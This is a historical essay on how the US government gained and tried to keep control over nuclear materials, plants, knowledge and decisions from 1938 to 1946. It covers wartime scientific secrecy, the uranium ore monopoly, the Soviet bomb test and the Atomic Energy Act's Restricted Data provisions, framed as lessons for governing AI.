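# The State Monopoly over Nuclear Technology, Its Costs, and What It Teaches about AI

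## The atomic bomb project and what it left in government hands, 1938–1945

The Manhattan Project was the United States Army's secret wartime programme to build an atomic bomb. The Army took over the work in 1942, tested a weapon in New Mexico in July 1945, and dropped two more on Hiroshima and Nagasaki that August. When Japan surrendered, the American government owned the world's only plants that could make the explosive material for an atomic bomb, and it controlled most of the knowledge needed to run them. It had a state monopoly, which means exclusive government control of a technology's materials, plants, knowledge and decisions. A government can hold or lose each of these four separately. For example, it may keep its plants long after a rival has learned how they work, or keep its secrets while losing control of the ore.

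Some people who argue about artificial intelligence (AI) return to this history because it is a rare case in which influential people inside a state with a technological monopoly seriously considered giving it up, as Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) point out in *International Control of Powerful Technology*. Others want a legal model. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) cite the physicists' wartime self-censorship and the secrecy law that followed as precedents for classifying AI research.

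### Fission and the two routes to a bomb

In December 1938 the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, working in Berlin, found that a neutron (an uncharged particle in an atom's core, or nucleus) could split a uranium nucleus. This splitting, called fission, releases a great deal of energy. By March 1939 physicists in New York and Paris had established that it also releases two or three neutrons, which can split further nuclei and release more neutrons in a chain reaction. In a large enough lump of the right material (a critical mass), the reaction grows so fast that the lump explodes within a fraction of a second.

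Only about 0.7 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that can sustain a chain reaction. More than 99 per cent is uranium-238, which cannot do so by itself. Isotopes are forms of one element that differ in weight but behave almost identically in chemical reactions, so engineers had to separate these two by their tiny difference in mass. At Oak Ridge, Tennessee, one plant pumped a uranium gas through thousands of porous barriers, which the lighter molecules cross slightly more often. Another used magnets to bend beams of charged uranium atoms, because the lighter atoms follow a tighter curve. Both plants had to be enormous because a single barrier enriches the gas very little, and a single magnetic machine, though it separates the isotopes far better, collects only a tiny quantity of material.

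The other route makes a new element, plutonium. Uranium-238 turns into plutonium within days of absorbing a neutron. Plutonium also sustains a chain reaction, and chemists can separate it from uranium by ordinary, though dangerous, chemical methods. The neutrons come from a nuclear reactor, which holds natural uranium inside a moderator, a light substance that slows neutrons without absorbing too many of them. Slow neutrons split uranium-235 more readily. The practical choices of moderator were heavy water and graphite, a form of carbon. The Army built graphite reactors at Hanford in Washington State, with chemical plants beside them to extract the plutonium from the radioactive fuel. The Hiroshima bomb used uranium-235 and the Nagasaki bomb used plutonium, both of which are commonly called fissile material.

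The Manhattan Project was largely an industrial undertaking, as its spending shows. The historian of nuclear secrecy Alex Wellerstein (2013), in *The price of the Manhattan Project*, puts the total to the end of 1945 at $1.89 billion, of which 63 per cent went to Oak Ridge and 21 per cent to Hanford. Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory where J. Robert Oppenheimer's scientists designed the weapons, received 4 per cent. Nearly three-quarters of the total paid for building plants, and the rest for running them. The workforce reached 125,310 in June 1944, but people left constantly. Hanford lost a fifth of its construction workers in an average month. Wellerstein (2013), in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*, therefore estimates that about half a million people had worked on the project by the time it had made its bombs.

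No company had a reason to spend on that scale for a product with one conceivable customer and no proof that it would work. Few governments could afford to. France did important early work but fell to Germany in June 1940. According to the Department of Energy's *Manhattan Project* (2010), Britain lacked the resources for a full programme while it was fighting for survival, and sent its scientists to the American sites instead. Gottstein's *Werner Heisenberg and the German Uranium Project* (2016) recounts that the physicist judged a bomb possible in principle but thought German industry could not build one during the war, and that the government dropped the attempt in 1942.

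### The physicists' own censorship

Secrecy began before any government asked for it. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee physicist, began thinking about chain reactions in 1933. In Britain, he patented the idea and persuaded the government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he proposed that nuclear physicists in a few friendly countries share dangerous results only among themselves. Weart's *Scientists with a secret* describes how Szilard, by then in New York, took his case to Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, after fission had made the danger concrete. Fermi answered "Nuts!" Szilard later recalled that both men thought they were being conservative, Fermi by playing down a remote possibility and Szilard by assuming the worst and taking precautions.

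On 15 March 1939, as the Columbia group finished writing up its evidence that fission releases neutrons, German troops marched into what remained of Czechoslovakia. The group sent its papers to the *Physical Review* the next day. Szilard then pressed for a delay in publication, and Fermi, though he thought publishing was basic to scientific morality, agreed to go along with the majority. Szilard's circle cabled Paris with a scheme that would let authors keep credit for their discoveries. They would submit papers as usual, and the journal would certify the date of discovery but delay printing while manuscripts circulated among laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark.

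British physicists agreed to withhold publication, but Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris, which had just published its own neutron results, refused. Joliot disliked secrecy on principle, and he doubted that everyone would keep a pact promoted, as far as he knew, by only two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group. If he held back and somebody else published, his team might also lose the money it needed to develop nuclear power. He didn't expect privately circulated papers to stay out of Germany either. His doubts were reasonable, and his team's refusal alone was enough to stop the plan in 1939.

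Scientists revived their effort to keep fission research secret in 1940, still without government involvement. Quist reports in *Security Classification of Information*, a history of American secrecy rules, that at a meeting of the government's uranium committee that April, an admiral told the scientists to impose whatever censorship they thought necessary, since the government would do nothing. In June the physicist Gregory Breit set up a committee to which journals sent fission papers for review before printing. Sensitive papers went to a short list of researchers and kept their original dates, and the *Physical Review* printed them in 1946, as APS News (2024) recounts. The review missed some papers, including one in which Berkeley scientists announced the discovery of neptunium, the element between uranium and plutonium. The British embassy protested its publication. A Soviet physicist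 noticed how few American papers on the nucleus were appearing and concluded from this that the work had become secret.

The best-known of the withheld papers concerned graphite. In the spring of 1940 Fermi and Herbert Anderson found that carbon absorbs few enough neutrons to serve as a moderator, and Columbia withheld the figure. In January 1941 Walther Bothe in Heidelberg measured German graphite, found that it absorbed too many neutrons, and advised against using it. Germany turned to heavy water and never had enough. Quist suggests that the German programme might have gone quite differently if its scientists had seen the American result, and the episode has become the standard proof that scientific secrecy can work.

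Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, give good reason to doubt it. Neither side measured absorption directly. Both let neutrons spread through a block, measured the distance they typically travelled (*L*), and calculated

σ_absorption = 1 / (3 *N*² σ_scattering *L*²),

where *N* is the number of atoms in a given volume and each σ expresses the chance of a kind of collision. Both used a scattering value about a fifth too low, so both overestimated absorption. Park and colleagues recalculated the results with modern values. Pure carbon comes out at 3.2 millibarns (the unit for such chances), the best American graphite at 4.1, and Bothe's at 7.7. His samples really were bad. They contained about seven parts per million of boron, which captures neutrons voraciously, whereas American manufacturers had an unusually clean petroleum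 coke from Pennsylvania to start from. German makers had imported American coke until January 1940 and then had to make do with worse.

Bothe did not know that the fault lay in the impurities rather than in carbon itself, and he would have learned this from the withheld American paper. But Wilhelm Hanle at Göttingen detected the boron within months, so the explanation was available inside the German programme anyway. The programme still lacked clean coke. Withholding the paper probably delayed Germany somewhat and deprived it of an idea or two, but the shortage of raw material did more to keep it from building a graphite reactor.

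### Army command and compartments

In June 1940 Vannevar Bush, an engineer who headed the Carnegie Institution, persuaded President Roosevelt to create the National Defense Research Committee, through which civilian scientists would work on weapons. To reassure military officers who doubted that professors could keep quiet, the committee adopted compartmentalisation, under which nobody received secret information beyond what his own task required. Quist shows that General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project after the Army took charge, inherited this rule from the scientists' own administrators and tightened it, though he usually gets the credit or the blame for it. Under Groves, the Army split blueprints among offices, spread orders for raw materials over many suppliers, and sometimes had parts of one machine made and assembled in different places.

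The project's secrecy was meant to do more than keep information from Germany. Groves testified in 1954 that if he had shown his laboratory heads the whole project, they would have been "frittering from one thing to another". His deputy, Kenneth Nichols, recalled saying in 1950 that such secrecy was essential to avoid interference with the command and was possible only in wartime.

Compartmentalization also delayed the project, though it is hard to establish by how much. Szilard told a Senate committee in December 1945 that it had kept American scientists from realising in 1940 that they could separate enough uranium-235 for a bomb. British scientists, who did not work under such restrictions, realised this and told Washington in 1941. Szilard claimed that without the delay, the bombs would have been ready before the invasion of Europe. He had quarrelled with the Army for years, and his claim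 cannot be tested. The evidence of delay is stronger for thermal diffusion, a method of enriching uranium. The Navy had a pilot plant for it by 1942, and Groves knew of it, yet the Manhattan Project took up the method only in 1944. Szilard said that at least two scientists had to break the rules to bring it to Oppenheimer's attention. An Army representative later credited the resulting plant with shortening the war by a week.

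The government had mixed success in keeping the project secret. Wartime censorship restrained the press, and the public learned nothing of substance before Hiroshima. Yet security officers opened more than 1,500 investigations of leaks, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* (2014). Oppenheimer said after the war that by late 1944 probably every physicist in the country knew what Los Alamos was for. Officials writing the project's internal history in 1944 believed they had stopped foreign spies, but they were wrong, as Aftergood notes in *“Ingenuity” Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage* (2014).

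### Hidden money

Under the Constitution, Congress decides what the government spends. At first the War Department paid for the bomb with money that Congress had approved for other purposes. By 1944 that was no longer enough, and officials asked a few congressional leaders for $800 million, which the leaders placed under the heading "expediting production". Catie Edmondson, a *New York Times* reporter who reconstructed the episode, says in Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project* that only seven or eight members of Congress knew what the money was for. She searched the floor debates and found that nobody had asked about it.

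The project was difficult to hide from Congress because it had 120,000 employees. Robert Patterson, the Under Secretary of War, had been turning members away, and in *Memorandum for the Secretary of War* (Patterson, 1945) he described "growing restlessness and impatience" in Congress. The War Department had refused to let Harry Truman's Senate committee visit Hanford. Albert Engel, a Republican on the House subcommittee for military spending, had heard rumours of waste and threatened to demand an investigation. Patterson and Groves went to see Engel and two colleagues, and Patterson told them that he himself did not know the nature of the project. By then it had cost $1.2 billion. Patterson proposed to show Engel a rough breakdown of spending on land, roads and housing, which he thought would satisfy him "for the time being". He also suggested that a small, reliable party of members might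 tour the two main sites. Engel eventually saw Oak Ridge, but his questions did not change the programme.

This arrangement let Groves commit hundreds of millions of dollars to several untried processes at once without defending the choice to anyone outside a small circle, which probably sped up the making of the bomb. Congress also paid for a new kind of weapon, and for the industry to go on producing it, before most of its members knew that either existed.

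### What the Smyth Report released and withheld

On 12 August 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the government published *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, a technical history of the project by the Princeton physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth (1945). In his preface, Smyth justified the history on the grounds that citizens bear the ultimate responsibility for policy and can exercise it wisely "only if they are informed". Bush and his colleague James Conant had proposed such a history in 1944 for much the same reason.

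Groves wanted the Smyth Report published partly because hundreds of thousands of people were about to go home and talk, and he wanted a clear line between what they could and couldn't say. Wellerstein (2017), in *The Smyth Report*, describes the book as a kind of declassification guide: veterans of the project could discuss what was in it, and had to assume that everything else was still secret. In the foreword, Groves threatened anyone who went further with penalties under the Espionage Act. He also asked for more scientists to be named, reasoning that people who had received credit would be less tempted to reveal secrets to claim it. The British disliked the plan, and some officials thought it would help the Soviet Union. Truman, now president, made the final decision.

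The Smyth Report described where the sites were, how fission and chain reactions work, and which methods the Army had used to separate isotopes. The rules allowed Smyth to print what scientists already knew, what they could easily work out, or what had no real bearing on production. He therefore left out plutonium metallurgy, much of the chemistry, and the implosion method, in which explosives squeeze a plutonium core until it goes critical. Wellerstein (2012), in *Los Alamos and the Smyth Report*, counts two paragraphs on Hanford, which had consumed a fifth of the budget. The published account was thus mainly about physicists, and chemists wrote to Smyth for years to complain. The omissions made sense for security, because engineering know-how was harder for a rival to reproduce than the physics. But competent scientists could still go beyond what the report contained. According to Physics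 Today's *Openness and secrecy* (2012), nine physicists at the University of Pennsylvania used it that autumn to work out further results on their own.

### The four holdings in August 1945

The government owned all the enriched uranium and plutonium it had made, and with British help it was already trying to buy up the world's uranium ore. Its hold on the plants was the firmest of the four. Private companies operated Oak Ridge and Hanford under contract, but the government owned them, and any rival would need years and a large part of a national economy to build equivalents. But the plants needed people, and more than 10,000 left in September 1945 alone.

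Knowledge was much harder for the government to own, though it tried to do so through patents. By the end of 1946 its patent officers had recorded 5,600 inventions from the project, covering everything from raw ore to the finished bomb, and approved some 2,100 secret patent applications. But the basic physics was in libraries everywhere, British scientists had worked throughout the project, and Soviet agents had copied some of its most sensitive designs. Only the practical experience of making the plants run remained exclusive, and other countries could acquire that by trying.

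Very few people made the decisions. Smyth records that when the Top Policy Group met in December 1941 to approve the reorganisation of the work, the vice-president, the secretary of war and Bush were the only members who attended. The number of decision-makers had grown only slightly by April 1945, when Groves told the secretary of war that the country's future would be "much safer" if it continued to lead in atomic weapons. No statute specified who should make such decisions in peacetime, or who could see the information behind them, until Congress settled both questions in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946.

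## The attempt to control the world's uranium, 1943–1949

Uranium ore looked easier for the government to monopolise than knowledge. Any competent physicist could read about fission, but nobody could make either kind of bomb without uranium, and most of the rich ore then known came from one mine in the Belgian Congo. In October 1939 Roosevelt received a letter about uranium from Szilard and Albert Einstein. According to Adamson (2017), in *The secret search for uranium in Cold War Morocco*, their main concern was how the United States would secure a supply if Germany took most of the world's ore. From 1943 Groves also sought control of ore that his own plants did not need, to keep it from other countries, above all the Soviet Union.

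### The Congo ore and the closing of the market

The Shinkolobwe mine in the Congo yielded ore with 65 per cent uranium oxide or more, while miners elsewhere considered 0.03 per cent good. Its Belgian owner, Union Minière du Haut-Katanga, had closed it in 1937. The company mined for radium, hardly anyone but potters wanted the uranium, and it already held thirty years' supply. Its director, Edgar Sengier, moved to New York in 1939. The next year, fearing that Germany would seize the Congo, he shipped 1,139 tonnes of ore to a warehouse on Staten Island, in some two thousand drums marked "uranium ore". When he met American officials in March 1942 to discuss metals, they were interested only in cobalt. Nichols came to his office that September and wrote out an eight-sentence agreement on a yellow legal pad. It gave the Army the Staten Island ore and first claim on another 2,700 tonnes in the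 Congo. By the end of 1946, the Congo had supplied 68 per cent of the uranium oxide that the Manhattan Project collected.

At the same time, governments closed the small existing uranium market. In January 1943 the War Production Board, which rationed materials, banned the sale of uranium for pottery glazes, and the Army bought up the stocks. At Britain's urging, Canada secretly bought shares in Eldorado, which owned the second most important mine, and announced in January 1944 that it had taken over the company. But in March 1943 the United States sent the Soviet Union 680 kilograms of uranium as wartime aid, because Groves thought that a refusal would reveal the American project.

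### The survey and the Combined Development Trust

Groves could not buy up the world's ore until he knew where it was. According to the Nuclear Museum's *Combined Development Trust* (2014), he set up a secret survey under the code name Murray Hill. Its staff went through tens of thousands of documents, mostly in foreign languages, and compiled information on more than fifty countries. The Army and the chemical company Union Carbide created the Union Mines Development Corporation to do the geological work, and the firm shared the 18th floor of Union Carbide's New York building with the survey's Army office, the Nuclear Museum notes.

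On 13 June 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill agreed to create the Combined Development Trust, chaired by Groves, with American, British and Canadian trustees. The Trust was to buy or reserve uranium and thorium abroad. Thorium is a metal that turns into the fissile isotope uranium-233 when it absorbs neutrons. The British and Americans shared the costs equally, but all the Trust's wartime uranium went to the United States, as the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum on Allocation by the British Members of the Combined Policy Committee* confirms. Britain later used its claim on the ore to bargain.

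The Trust's money bypassed normal appropriation and audit. Between 1944 and his resignation from the Trust in 1947, Groves deposited $37.5 million in a special account that the government's usual auditors did not check. The Nuclear Museum describes it as his personal bank account and attributes the arrangement to a wish to avoid congressional oversight. Sengier also had a special account, for the Army's earlier payments, and the Federal Reserve had instructions to ignore it.

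### What Belgium and others agreed to

Sengier reported that Shinkolobwe could yield about 9,000 tonnes more, but the mine had flooded and would take 18 to 20 months to reopen. Britain led the negotiations because British investors held 30 per cent of Union Minière and the Belgian government was in exile in London. The agreement took effect through letters exchanged on 26 September 1944. *The Belgian Minister for Foreign Affairs (Spaak) to the American Ambassador* (Spaak, 1944) set out its terms. Belgium would ensure the delivery, under contract, of about 3,440,000 pounds (1,560 tonnes) of uranium oxide. During that contract and for ten years afterwards, the United States and Britain would have first refusal of all uranium and thorium ore from the Congo. Belgium could keep some ore for research and industry, but could use it for energy only with their consent. In return, Belgium would share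 on fair terms in any commercial power they developed from Congolese ore. All parties were to treat the agreement as a military secret.

Belgium bargained well for a country weakened by the war. In the historian Jonathan Helmreich's account, *Gathering Rare Ores* (reviewed in Willame 1988), the American military wanted control of uranium for 99 years. By 1953 the Belgians had won good prices and help with nuclear research, though not the direct military aid they wanted for the Congo. When the Trust made two further contracts in 1945, the sellers insisted on a clause tying the price to gold, which American law forbade. Britain accepted the clause for its share, and the United States paid a 15 per cent premium instead.

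The Trust got less from negotiations outside Belgium, where, by Willame's summary, the Americans worked hard and gained little that was concrete. Thorium comes mainly from monazite, a heavy mineral found in beach sands, and the largest known deposits were in Brazil and in Travancore, a princely state in southern India. Brazil signed an agreement with the United States in July 1945. Groves reported that by that December Britain was still negotiating with Travancore, but mining there had stopped and exports were under full control. His report appears in the U.S. State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Combined Policy Committee*, the body through which the three governments ran their atomic partnership. Thorium turned out not to matter for the monopoly, since no country used it for its first bomb. Groves was also seeking complete control of Portugal's uranium. Sweden, which had large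 deposits of poor ore, refused to give the Trust a claim on them.

### Groves's 97 per cent

On 3 December 1945, Groves wrote to Secretary of War Patterson that the Trust's group of nations controlled an estimated 97 per cent of uranium output from the countries then producing it (Groves 1945, *The Chairman of the Combined Development Trust (Groves) to the Chairman*). The Nuclear Museum overstates this as 97 per cent of the world's uranium ore. His estimates for ore still in the ground were less reassuring. South Africa had 60 per cent and Sweden 40 per cent of the large deposits of poorer ore that companies could soon develop. The Trust's group had only 35 per cent of the poorest ore, which a country might exploit in ten years or more if it ignored the cost, and Russia and Argentina had the rest. Groves also told Patterson that complete control was impossible.

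The policy could still work if rich ore was rare and poor ore was not worth mining. Groves told the committee that he had no evidence of rich deposits in the Soviet Union, and its members heard that mining the poor ones would take "a revolution in extraction technique". He hoped to dig out the Congo's ore within ten years. The committee reaffirmed the aim of exclusive control over all the world's deposits, at least until the powers could reach a wider arrangement. In 1946 the United States proposed one, under which an international authority would have controlled the world's uranium and thorium, but the Soviet Union rejected it.

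Groves wrote that Russian ore would probably remain unavailable unless the Soviet government "completely disregarded" the costs of production. But any government that badly wanted a bomb could afford to disregard them, because ore was a tiny part of the expense. The Manhattan Project spent $27.6 million on raw materials up to the end of 1946, about 1.5 per cent of the project's total cost of $1.89 billion up to the end of 1945. On those figures, paying ten times as much for ore would have raised the total cost by only about 13 per cent.

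The technical obstacle was smaller than the committee believed, too. Gold miners commonly worked rock that held a fifth of an ounce of gold per ton. The Army was already getting uranium from very poor material in Colorado and the neighbouring states, where companies had mined for vanadium, a metal used to harden steel, and left behind sands with about a quarter of one per cent uranium oxide. Chenoweth (1997), in *Raw Materials Activities of the Manhattan Project on the Colorado Plateau*, puts the yield of the region's vanadium mills at 2,698,000 pounds of oxide, nearly four-fifths of the amount in the 1944 Belgian contract. The Army paid little more than half as much per ton for this uranium as for Congolese uranium. The chemical extraction plainly worked, although uranium from new mines would have cost more, because the vanadium companies had already paid to dig and crush this rock.

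A percentage of world output was also a poor measure of what a rival could do. Groves assumed that the smallest practical working stock for an atomic project was 100 tons of uranium and thorium. Making a Nagasaki-type bomb required passing about 24 tonnes of uranium through a reactor. A country therefore needed hundreds of tons to get started, and it could find them even while the Trust controlled nearly all of the world's ore trade.

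### Where the Soviet Union found its uranium

Soviet territory was known to contain uranium. Physics Today's *Soviet uranium boosters* describes how, before the First World War, miners dug uranium and radium ore at Tiuia-Muiun in Central Asia and merchants shipped it abroad for processing and sale. But much of the country remained unexplored. After 1945 Soviet geologists found promising deposits in Tajikistan and Kazakhstan, in places so remote that roads and facilities would take years to build.

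Most of the early ore therefore came from countries occupied by the Red Army. The Ore Mountains, on the border between Germany and Czechoslovakia, had produced uranium since the nineteenth century. Jáchymov, on the Czechoslovak side, was among the first places in the world to mine it as the main product. Groves's letter to Patterson named neither country. On the German side, the Soviet-run company Wismut began production in 1947. By 1990 it had extracted 230,400 tonnes of uranium, nearly thirty times what the Manhattan Project had gathered in total. In Tajikistan, the Leninabad combine, founded in 1945, became the first Soviet plant to make uranium concentrate, and by 1953 it was processing up to a million tons of ore a year. The Soviet authorities and their allies sent prisoners and conscripted workers to the mines in all three regions. This forced labour was one way of disregarding costs,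 and it put much of the burden on the miners.

The Nuclear Museum estimates that by 1948 the Soviet Union was mining enough uranium to enrich it on an industrial scale. Stalin also knew something about the Trust's work. Donald Maclean, a diplomat at the British embassy in Washington from 1944 to 1948, was a Soviet agent. Groves had asked for the survey's findings to be kept from American citizens as well, in case they tried to profit from them.

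Western governments' own searches then helped show how common uranium is. In 1946 they had feared that Shinkolobwe would run out within a year, and the Trust and its successor offered incentives for exploration in Canada, South Africa and Australia. The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that took over from the Army in 1947, built on the wartime surveys of the Colorado Plateau, and in the 1950s France and the United States secretly searched Morocco. The US Geological Survey later described deposits in the mountain belts of North and South America, the Canadian Shield, Europe and central and southern Africa, and in the phosphate beds of Florida, Idaho and Montana. Kazakhstan, the largest producer today, was part of the Soviet Union throughout the years when Groves was trying to keep uranium out of Soviet hands.

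### Forecasts and the test of 29 August 1949

How long people expected the monopoly to last depended partly on what they believed about ore. In his 1945 letter, Groves named Russia and possibly Sweden as the only countries that might challenge the Trust's group in the near future, and he considered Russia's raw materials far inferior. By 1948 he was stressing industry instead, declaring in the *Saturday Evening Post* that the Soviet Union had too little precision industry and technical skill, and too few scientists, to come close to repeating the American achievement, according to the Nuclear Museum. Many of the project's scientists expected a much shorter lead because they did not consider the physics a secret and doubted that so large a country could lack usable uranium.

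On 29 August 1949 the Soviet Union exploded a plutonium bomb in Kazakhstan. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), founded two years earlier, had not expected one so soon. In *The Nuclear Spies*, a history of atomic intelligence, Houghton asks why American intelligence correctly judged in wartime that Germany was far behind, yet gave no warning of the Soviet test. According to the Nuclear Museum, neither Groves nor anyone else on the Western side had a good idea of how much uranium the Soviet Union was extracting and refining. This ignorance contributed to the failure. The scientists' reasoning held up better because it did not depend on that figure.

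A shortage of uranium probably delayed the Soviet test. The Soviet side itself admitted that the uranium its search teams acquired around the end of the war saved the programme at least a year, so a lack of ore was holding it back at that point. The Army had contributed to the shortage by removing uranium from Stassfurt, a German town in the zone already assigned to Soviet occupation. In April 1945 Alsos, the Army's scientific intelligence mission in Europe, reached a plant there that stored Belgian uranium. Over ten days it removed about 910 tonnes of uranium ore and compounds, enough to have helped the Soviet programme considerably in its first year or two.

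The Trust's contracts are harder to credit with any delay. They kept Congolese ore off the market, but according to Willame, Helmreich concluded that the Allies greatly overestimated how hard hostile powers would compete to buy uranium and underestimated Soviet technical ability. Helmreich judged the attempt at total control unrealistic, even megalomaniac. The Soviet Union was also short of uranium partly because it had barely prospected its own territory before the war. Denying it uranium may have delayed its programme by some months, perhaps a year, mostly through the uranium taken from Stassfurt. The Trust was much more successful as a buyer for the United States, which received the Congo's entire wartime output.

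## The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 and information secret from birth

The Army held its ore contracts, plants and bombs under wartime powers, and Congress had never voted on who should hold them in peacetime. In October 1945 Truman asked Congress for a law. Wellerstein (2012) recounts in *A tale of openness and secrecy* that Truman admitted restricting scientific communication "may seem drastic and far-reaching", but argued that the bomb involved forces of nature too dangerous for the usual rules. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which he signed ten months later, took atomic energy away from the Army. As later governments interpreted it, the Act also made information about atomic energy secret from the moment anybody produced it.

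### The May-Johnson bill and the scientists' revolt

Congress had a finished bill within days of Truman's message. According to Quist's *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act*, two War Department lawyers, Kenneth Royall and William Marbury, had drafted it, largely from a text by Bush and Conant. Representative Andrew May and Senator Edwin Johnson sponsored it. The bill proposed a commission with sole custody of ores, plants, technical information and patents, and a full-time administrator and deputy to run the work. In some circumstances the president could appoint military officers to both posts.

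May allowed a single day of hearings, at which Groves and Bush supported the bill. Even Oppenheimer saw no pressing problem with it. But many scientists at Chicago, Oak Ridge and Los Alamos objected to the haste and to the prospect of permanent military influence. Szilard and others went to Washington to lobby Congress. The protesters formed the Federation of Atomic Scientists, which had a small office and one secretary, and won the support of women's clubs, trade unions and farmers (National WWII Museum, *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946*).

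May gave them a second day of hearings. Szilard and Herbert Anderson, who had measured carbon with Fermi in 1940, warned that such a strict law would keep young scientists out of the field. A petition from Chicago and Oak Ridge argued that the new body would be "virtually immune from outside criticism or review", because its security rules could hide the decisions that critics would want to examine.

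Truman withdrew his support. A special Senate committee under Brien McMahon, a Connecticut Democrat, then spent most of November and December learning nuclear physics, with the physicist Edward Condon as its adviser.

### From "dissemination" to "control"

McMahon introduced his own bill on 20 December. Its section 9, headed "Dissemination of Information", distinguished basic information from technical information. Scientists could freely publish basic information, which included theory and results but not the techniques for achieving them. A physicist could have written that reactors make plutonium, but not how Hanford's chemists extracted it. The government was to release technical information too, "with the utmost liberality" that the president's policies allowed, according to the bill's text as quoted in Wikipedia's *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*.

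This division was already in doubt before the spy story broke. In January 1946 the witness W. H. Davis told the senators that basic knowledge and practical know-how "run into one another in indescribable confusion". Johnson, who sat on McMahon's committee, said that month that he could not recall a single physicist who thought the peaceful and military uses could be separated. As he understood them, a country that had processed uranium for power was about 75 per cent of the way to a weapon. If the physicists were right, Congress could not release the information about power without releasing much of the information about bombs.

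Igor Gouzenko, a cipher clerk at the Soviet embassy in Ottawa, defected in September 1945 with documents that exposed a network of informants. The Canadian prime minister, Mackenzie King, made no public statement until 15 February 1946. The two judges of a Royal Commission (1946) advised the government to keep the suspects from communicating with outsiders or each other, because such contact would defeat the purpose of the inquiry. The cases the commission examined included that of Allan Nunn May, a British physicist who had worked on the wartime reactor project in Montreal and had given Soviet agents information and small samples of uranium.

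In Quist's account, Congress already doubted that the Espionage Act of 1917 could protect atomic information, and the Canadian news added to that doubt. By the summer the senators had replaced section 9 with a section 10, headed "Control of Information". Nunn May's case was a poor argument for such a large change, because he was an insider who had betrayed official secrets, and a British court convicted him that spring under an existing law. The new section could also apply to people who had never held an official secret. But the senators had no workable dividing line to defend, and the spy scare made it politically hard to look for one.

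The House passed its version in July by 265 votes to 79, according to the encyclopedia article *United States Atomic Energy Act of 1946*. Truman signed the compromise text on 1 August, and the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) took over from the Army on 1 January 1947.

### What the government now owned by law

In its final form, the U.S. Congress' *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* (1946) made the AEC the sole owner of all present and future fissile material in the United States. The commission could supply some to researchers and doctors, but never enough for a bomb. The act also made it a crime for Americans to take part, even indirectly, in producing fissile material abroad. Congress was less strict about ore. Companies could still own mines, but they needed a licence to transfer more than trivial quantities of mined uranium or thorium. The government reserved the uranium in public land for itself.

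The AEC also became the sole owner of the plants that made fissile material, except for research equipment too small to make enough for a bomb within a reasonable time. Companies could keep operating Oak Ridge and Hanford under contract, subject to frequent inspection. Congress abolished patents on inventions useful only for weapons or for making fissile material.

The AEC's five commissioners took over the decisions that Groves and a few officials had made during the war. The president appointed them with the Senate's consent and could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. They could hold no other job, which kept serving officers out. The president decided each year how much fissile material the plants should produce, and the AEC could make weapons only with his express consent, renewed at least once a year. Only he could order the AEC to hand weapons over to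 the armed forces. A Military Liaison Committee could object to the AEC's actions, and the secretary of war or the navy, if he agreed with the objection, could take the dispute to the president.

### How Restricted Data works

Congress created a new legal category, Restricted Data, to control knowledge. Section 10 defined it as "all data concerning" making or using atomic weapons, producing fissile material, or using that material to generate power. The definition excluded only what the AEC decided it could publish "without adversely affecting the common defense and security".

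Under ordinary classification, information becomes secret in law only when a government official judges that its release would do harm and marks it secret. Restricted Data instead covers a whole subject, and no official has to judge or mark anything. The phrase "all data concerning" sets no limit on who produced the data, where, or with whose money. If a professor with no government connection calculated the critical mass of a bomb on a blackboard, the result would fall within the definition as soon as the professor wrote it down.

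Officials had to exercise judgement only when somebody wanted information released. The AEC then had to determine that publication would do no harm. If its staff were busy, unsure or inattentive, the information stayed secret, whereas under ordinary rules it would have stayed unrestricted. The 1946 standard was also severe, because Congress did not ask the AEC to weigh a small risk to security against a large benefit to science.

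Lawyers and officials later called such information "born secret" or "born classified", though neither phrase appears in the Act. Congress forbade people to pass Restricted Data to anyone without permission to see it, but did not forbid them to produce it. As Quist points out, an inventor without a security clearance could therefore create information and then, oddly, have no right to possess it. The rule looked less strange in 1946 than it would later, since nearly all such information then came from government laboratories that were already secret. It was unclear whether Congress meant to bind private citizens, and the government did not take the question to court until 1979.

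Before the AEC let anyone see Restricted Data, the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) had to report on that person's "character, associations, and loyalty". Contractors' employees went through the same check as the commission's own. Anyone who disclosed or acquired the data with intent to injure the United States could face death or life imprisonment, if the jury recommended it. If the intent was only to help a foreign country, the maximum was 20 years. Disclosing the data with reason to believe that it would be used to injure the United States or help a foreign country carried up to ten years. A scientist who published in good faith could defend himself against all these charges. But the AEC could ask a court to forbid a violation before it took place, without having to prove a motive.

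Congress kept a remnant of McMahon's first draft in section 10, which instructed the AEC to encourage the "free interchange of ideas and criticisms which is essential to scientific progress" but gave authors no right to publish. The same section barred the exchange of industrial atomic information with other countries, including wartime partners.

### Civilian control and peacetime secrecy

Many histories present the Act as a victory for civilian control, and the scientists did win the dispute over who would run atomic energy. The May-Johnson bill would have let military officers hold the two most powerful posts it created. Under the Act, the Army lost its plants, laboratories and bombs, and Groves resented how small a part the military kept. But the head of the AEC's weapons division had to be an officer. From Eisenhower's presidency onward, the armed forces also obtained custody of nearly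 every weapon, as The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946* notes, though they still needed presidential authority to use them.

The other reading is that the Act was a law about speech. Quist calls it the first American statute to set up a programme for restricting information, and the only other one is the 1954 law that replaced it. Congress had previously punished people for betraying defence secrets, and in 1917 it had let the patent office keep some private inventions secret in wartime, but it had never placed a whole field of science under control in peacetime. Quist quotes two writers who compared the AEC's secrecy to the magic of a tribe that keeps an image of its war god behind temple walls and forbids even its own attendants to see all of it.

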